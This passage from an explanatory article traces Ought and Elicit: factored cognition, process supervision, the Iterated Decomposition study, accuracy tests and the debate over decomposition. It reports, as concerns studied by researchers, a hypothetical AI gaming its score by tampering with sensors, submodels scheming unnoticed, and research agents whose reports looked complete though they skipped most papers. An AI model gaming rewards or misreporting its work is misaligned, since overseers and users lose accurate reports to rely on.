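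In 2025 the company began rebuilding Elicit around AI agents, which can plan and carry out longer pieces of research, so the literature-review workflow is no longer the centre of the product either. According to Elicit's 2026 update log, finding papers and extracting data from them are now skills within a single Research Agent. Users can also schedule the agent to look for new evidence on a topic every week.

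Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* reported that more than 2 million researchers had used the product. This is a running total, so it isn't comparable with the earlier monthly figures. The company's recruitment page, *Shape the future of research*, says "hundreds of thousands of researchers" already use it. The page also lists advancing AI safety as a reason to work there, on the grounds that customers pay Elicit for truthful answers in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

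## How far did the research assistant put factored cognition into practice?

In August 2022, Ought described Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition. This was partly true. Elicit answered a question through a series of small tasks, and the model doing each task often saw little more than the question and a single abstract. But Ought's engineers had decided in advance what the tasks would be, whereas in the thought experiment behind factored cognition, every assistant who gets a question can split it again.

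### The case for supervising process

By 2022 Ought called its general approach process supervision, which means building and checking an AI system based on its reasoning steps and not only its final results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published that April, describes a spectrum. At one end are systems that developers train end to end, adjusting every part to improve the final result. Ought's example was MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but the training rewards only good results, so nothing ensures that a person could understand what that part represents.

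Systems at the other end are made of steps that people understand and can check separately. Ought compared these to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

Ought had two main arguments for the second kind of system. One extended its earlier point that the results of long-range forecasts arrive too late to train on. Ought argued that if developers train only on results they can measure quickly, such as whether a video keeps people watching, AI will improve faster at holding attention and persuading people than at forecasting or policy. If a system worked in short steps, people could judge those steps without waiting for the final result.

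The other argument was about safety, and went beyond Stuhlmüller's 2019 worry about rewarding answers that only seem good. A capable enough system might be able to raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task well. Ought thought people could avoid this if they understood the role of each part of the system and had good reason to believe the part would fulfil it.

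Both arguments depend on factored cognition, the idea that long tasks can be broken into short steps that make sense on their own. Ought called breaking tasks down this way "the fundamental problem to solve".

Ought also saw how its approach might lose to end-to-end training, in which developers train all of a system's parts together. This can almost always improve the system's score on a given measure, but the parts then stop making sense separately. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems and moved to end-to-end training, a pattern researchers call the "bitter lesson". Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that blurred the roles of its parts, but one reader asked why anyone under pressure to improve results would build in such a rule. Another doubted that complex modular systems were easier to make safe, since thousands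 of lines of human-written code can also fail in ways that are hard to predict.

### One question through the workflow

In their OECD essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller used the question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" to show how Elicit worked in early 2022. Elicit first searched databases such as Semantic Scholar for papers likely to answer the question, including papers that used different words for the same ideas. A language model then read the abstract of each top result and wrote a one-sentence answer. Other steps extracted details such as who took part, what treatment they received and what the researchers measured, and a separate model identified randomised controlled trials.

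For a yes-or-no question, such as whether creatine improves cognition, GPT-3 also classified each abstract's answer as yes or no. To find criticism of a study, Elicit searched the papers that cited it and showed those most likely to question its methods. Users could also select the most useful results, and Elicit would look for more among the papers they cited and the papers that cited them.

According to its April 2022 plan, Ought had combined about ten such subtasks. Its engineers specified which ones depended on others. For example, Elicit had to rank the papers before it could extract claims from them. Each call to the largest models took more than a second, so the software ran tasks in parallel where possible and displayed results as they arrived.

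This made some of the work easy to check. A user could open an answer and see which part of the paper Elicit had used, whereas GPT-3 on its own gave a coherent answer with no sources. Mistakes in the search were harder to notice, because users could not see which papers Elicit had missed. One user told Ought in August 2022 that Elicit had missed several studies they expected to see in fields they knew well.

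That month someone asked Ought what a typical task for one of its smaller models, or submodels, might look like. Ought gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?", which asks whether both the participants and the researchers were kept unaware of who received the real treatment. Elicit could split this into a separate question for each group. The question about participants would then be split into whether there was a placebo and whether people knew they were getting it. To answer the first, Elicit could find the paragraphs about placebos and run a submodel on each with the question "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" The submodel could return an answer with a confidence level and the relevant phrases.

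This tree of questions closely resembles Ought's earlier example about the frog. But Ought gave the tree to illustrate its goal, and a person had worked out the questions. In April, Ought still listed automatic decomposition among its plans. If a researcher asked how caffeine affects longevity, a future Elicit would write its own review procedure. It might find the 1,000 most relevant papers, keep those published after 2015, pick out the randomised trials and drop any with fewer than 100 participants. The researcher could then change the procedure.

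The difference matters because factored cognition is supposed to help with questions that nobody has yet worked out how to divide. Engineers can build a fixed pipeline only for a job whose parts they already know.

### Hallucinated answers

In late 2021 Ought worked to improve the step that turned an abstract into a one-sentence answer. With few-shot prompting, GPT-3's answers were often irrelevant or hard to understand. Some were hallucinations, statements that the abstract did not support. Ought called GPT-3 "capable but unaligned" at this task, because it had the whole abstract and could have copied the most relevant sentence.

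Ought then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write these answers. They became more relevant and easier to understand, but at first the model hallucinated more. Further rounds of training on better data reduced the hallucinations without making the answers less relevant. When a reader of the April 2022 plan asked about the danger of wrong figures in biomedical research, Ought replied that it had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, "which is obviously still unacceptable".

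Splitting up the review did not prevent these errors, but it made them easier to find because a user could compare one sentence with one abstract. Such errors would be more serious in a long chain of steps. If each of seven steps is right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right less than half the time. Ought planned to add steps that checked earlier ones, including a model that would judge whether an abstract supported its summary.

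### Did more decomposition help?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Iterated Decomposition*, a study that Ought published in January 2023. In it, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tried to improve how Elicit answered questions about full papers. Elicit's existing method used one model to rank the paragraphs by relevance and a version of GPT-3 to answer the question from the top paragraph alone.

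The team ran this method on papers for which it already had correct answers. It built a viewer that recorded the inputs and outputs of every step, used it to find where answers had gone wrong, and improved the failing step. After several rounds, it tested the new versions on questions it had held back.

| Task | Test items | Existing method | Best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
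| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large improvements, though some of the tests were small. The extra steps helped GPT-3 use long papers. When the team instead put the paper into a single prompt, GPT-3 scored only 69% on identifying whether there was a placebo and 30% on describing it.

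It is less clear that imitating human reasoning helped. For the placebo question, the team combined two approaches. One listed the groups in the trial, described each one and asked whether any had received a placebo, as a person might. The other asked the same question of every paragraph and combined the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the second approach. A simple rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, only two trials behind the final system. But the rule was much worse at describing the placebo, and the team did not expect it to work for topics that papers discuss in more varied language.

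Adding steps did not always help either. When the existing method wrongly reported that a paper didn't mention whether participants had kept to the treatment, the cause was always that the ranking step had picked the wrong paragraph. The team replaced the ranking model with GPT-3 itself. It measured how probable GPT-3 found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" as a reply to the question, given each paragraph. If the sentence consists of t tokens, meaning words or parts of words, the score is

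exp[(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ)]

where each p is the probability GPT-3 gives to that token after the ones before it. The score is therefore a kind of average probability per token, and a low score suggests that the paragraph does contain the answer.

This change raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding a step to discard unneeded paragraphs then lowered it to 54%, as did adding a step to fill in missing context. With 135 answers, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Both steps also helped with identifying experiments. But the best result, 70%, came from giving GPT-3 examples of experts' answers and using neither extra step. This method also did best on the language-processing papers, which the team had not designed it for.

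Developers still designed the decompositions and left only occasional choices to the model. They also relied on correct answers to identify wrong results. That is a sensible way to debug a tool, but Ought had argued for process supervision largely because many important questions have no answers to check against. The study therefore didn't test whether process supervision works for such questions.

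Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually design and debug decompositions themselves. This would require more complex decompositions, tools that models could operate, and cheaper ways to run many steps. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" if the infrastructure could not scale.

### Tests of the finished product

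Outside researchers have since tested Elicit's accuracy. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) compared Elicit with human reviewers on a systematic review of psychological factors in skin conditions. Both extracted 602 pieces of data from 43 studies, and the researchers checked their answers against ones reached by consensus. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two were equally accurate.

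The company's own results are better. In May 2026 Elicit reported 96% accuracy for data extraction in a test across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The two tests used different material, so product improvements may not explain the difference in results.

All these figures are for the whole product, so they can't show how much decomposition contributed. The underlying model also affects performance. In December 2025 the company found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data and wrote reports better than three other leading models, with fewer hallucinations.

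### The dispute over problem factorization

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that breaking up problems was a dead end for aligning AI. Wentworth called the post a deliberately one-sided rant, but it made a substantial case that companies constantly need to divide thinking among people and do it badly. For example, Wentworth expected a business owner who knows what a contract is for, working with a lawyer who knows the law, to write a worse contract than an owner who knows both.

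An early Ought experiment, in which people took turns working on programming puzzles, seemed to support this. A participant had told Wentworth that people mostly repeated each other's work until someone ignored the shared notes and solved the puzzle alone. Wentworth also thought that a large tree would go wrong even if everyone in it meant well, because people would tend to pass up the most persuasive answers, whether or not they were true.

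Wentworth acknowledged that people can divide some kinds of work very well, as they do in factories. But an alignment method built on splitting problems would have to work on nearly all problems, and a single part that people couldn't split properly might ruin the result.

Byun, posting as jungofthewon, replied that trading real-world examples for and against was "an endless and uninteresting game". Byun was more interested in how alignment researchers could learn from results, for instance by preregistering experiments (publishing their plans before collecting data). Wentworth answered that everyday experience provides far more evidence than new experiments and takes much less effort to gather. Byun's suggestion was reasonable but did not address the examples.

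Another researcher defended the idea more directly, arguing that copies of an AI, unlike a company's staff, could all pursue the same goal, and that once someone had found a good way for them to cooperate, every copy could use it. This researcher had predicted that people would fail at the hardest puzzles in five- or ten-minute turns, and would have been more hopeful about 30-minute turns. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but replied that if alignment plans depended on it, testing it on people should be a priority.

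Elicit's progress with literature review does not settle this argument. Systematic reviewers had already worked out how to divide up their work, so Elicit could do well at literature review even if Wentworth was right about harder problems.

A forum user raised a different objection during Ought's question-and-answer session that month, arguing that the submodels might themselves be misaligned, and that if time limits or human feedback could make them safe, the same measures should work on a single large model. Ought replied that smaller models were less likely to be scheming unnoticed and would be easier for researchers to study. Narrow tasks would also make it easier to collect feedback and look for failures. Ought did not expect to avoid end-to-end training completely but thought that any reduction would help.

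Elicit did not fully meet these conditions. Some of its steps used small models, but others used GPT-3, the largest language model available when OpenAI released it.

### Reasoning models

The most capable AI systems have since moved away from Ought's approach. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and in the process the models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this result but calls the science of what such models do "far from settled".

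These successes weaken the case that complex tasks require systems built from separately supervised steps. They bear less on Ought's safety argument, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, but nobody can check a 30-year forecast today. Written reasoning also differs from factored cognition, because the text a model writes before an answer may not be what led to the answer, as Reppert and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a second model receives only that text and nothing else it could use to solve the task, the text must have contributed to its answer.

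Developers can also reward the individual steps that a single model writes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model trained to judge each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Ought's founders kept defending their approach after the spin-off. In January 2025 Elicit published an essay arguing that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, "cannot deliver safe, long-term intelligence". Stuhlmüller was more tentative in the 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, where he joked about having favoured process supervision when the team was "young and naive".

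Stuhlmüller still thought the original problem existed. The team had recently asked several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers the agents had actually analysed, models responded that they had not done all the work. Stuhlmüller argued that developers train models to produce convincing results, so a report can look complete even if the model skipped most of the reading. This was an informal test by a company that sells an alternative, but it illustrates the kind of failure Ought had worried about.

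Elicit now handles this by having its agent write a short program in a language the company designed. The program might screen a set of papers and then extract data from each one. Ordinary software runs the program, so Elicit can apply the same procedure to the 9,999th paper as to the fifth. Because the agent chooses the steps, this is closer than the old pipeline to the automatic decomposition Ought planned in 2022.

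However, the models that carry out those steps are trained on outcomes. The software can guarantee that a step ran, but not that the model reasoned well. Byun said that the company also has to avoid making the system so rigid that it runs into the bitter lesson. Stuhlmüller considered it an open question how much of the solution would come from checking the process and how much from better checks on the results.
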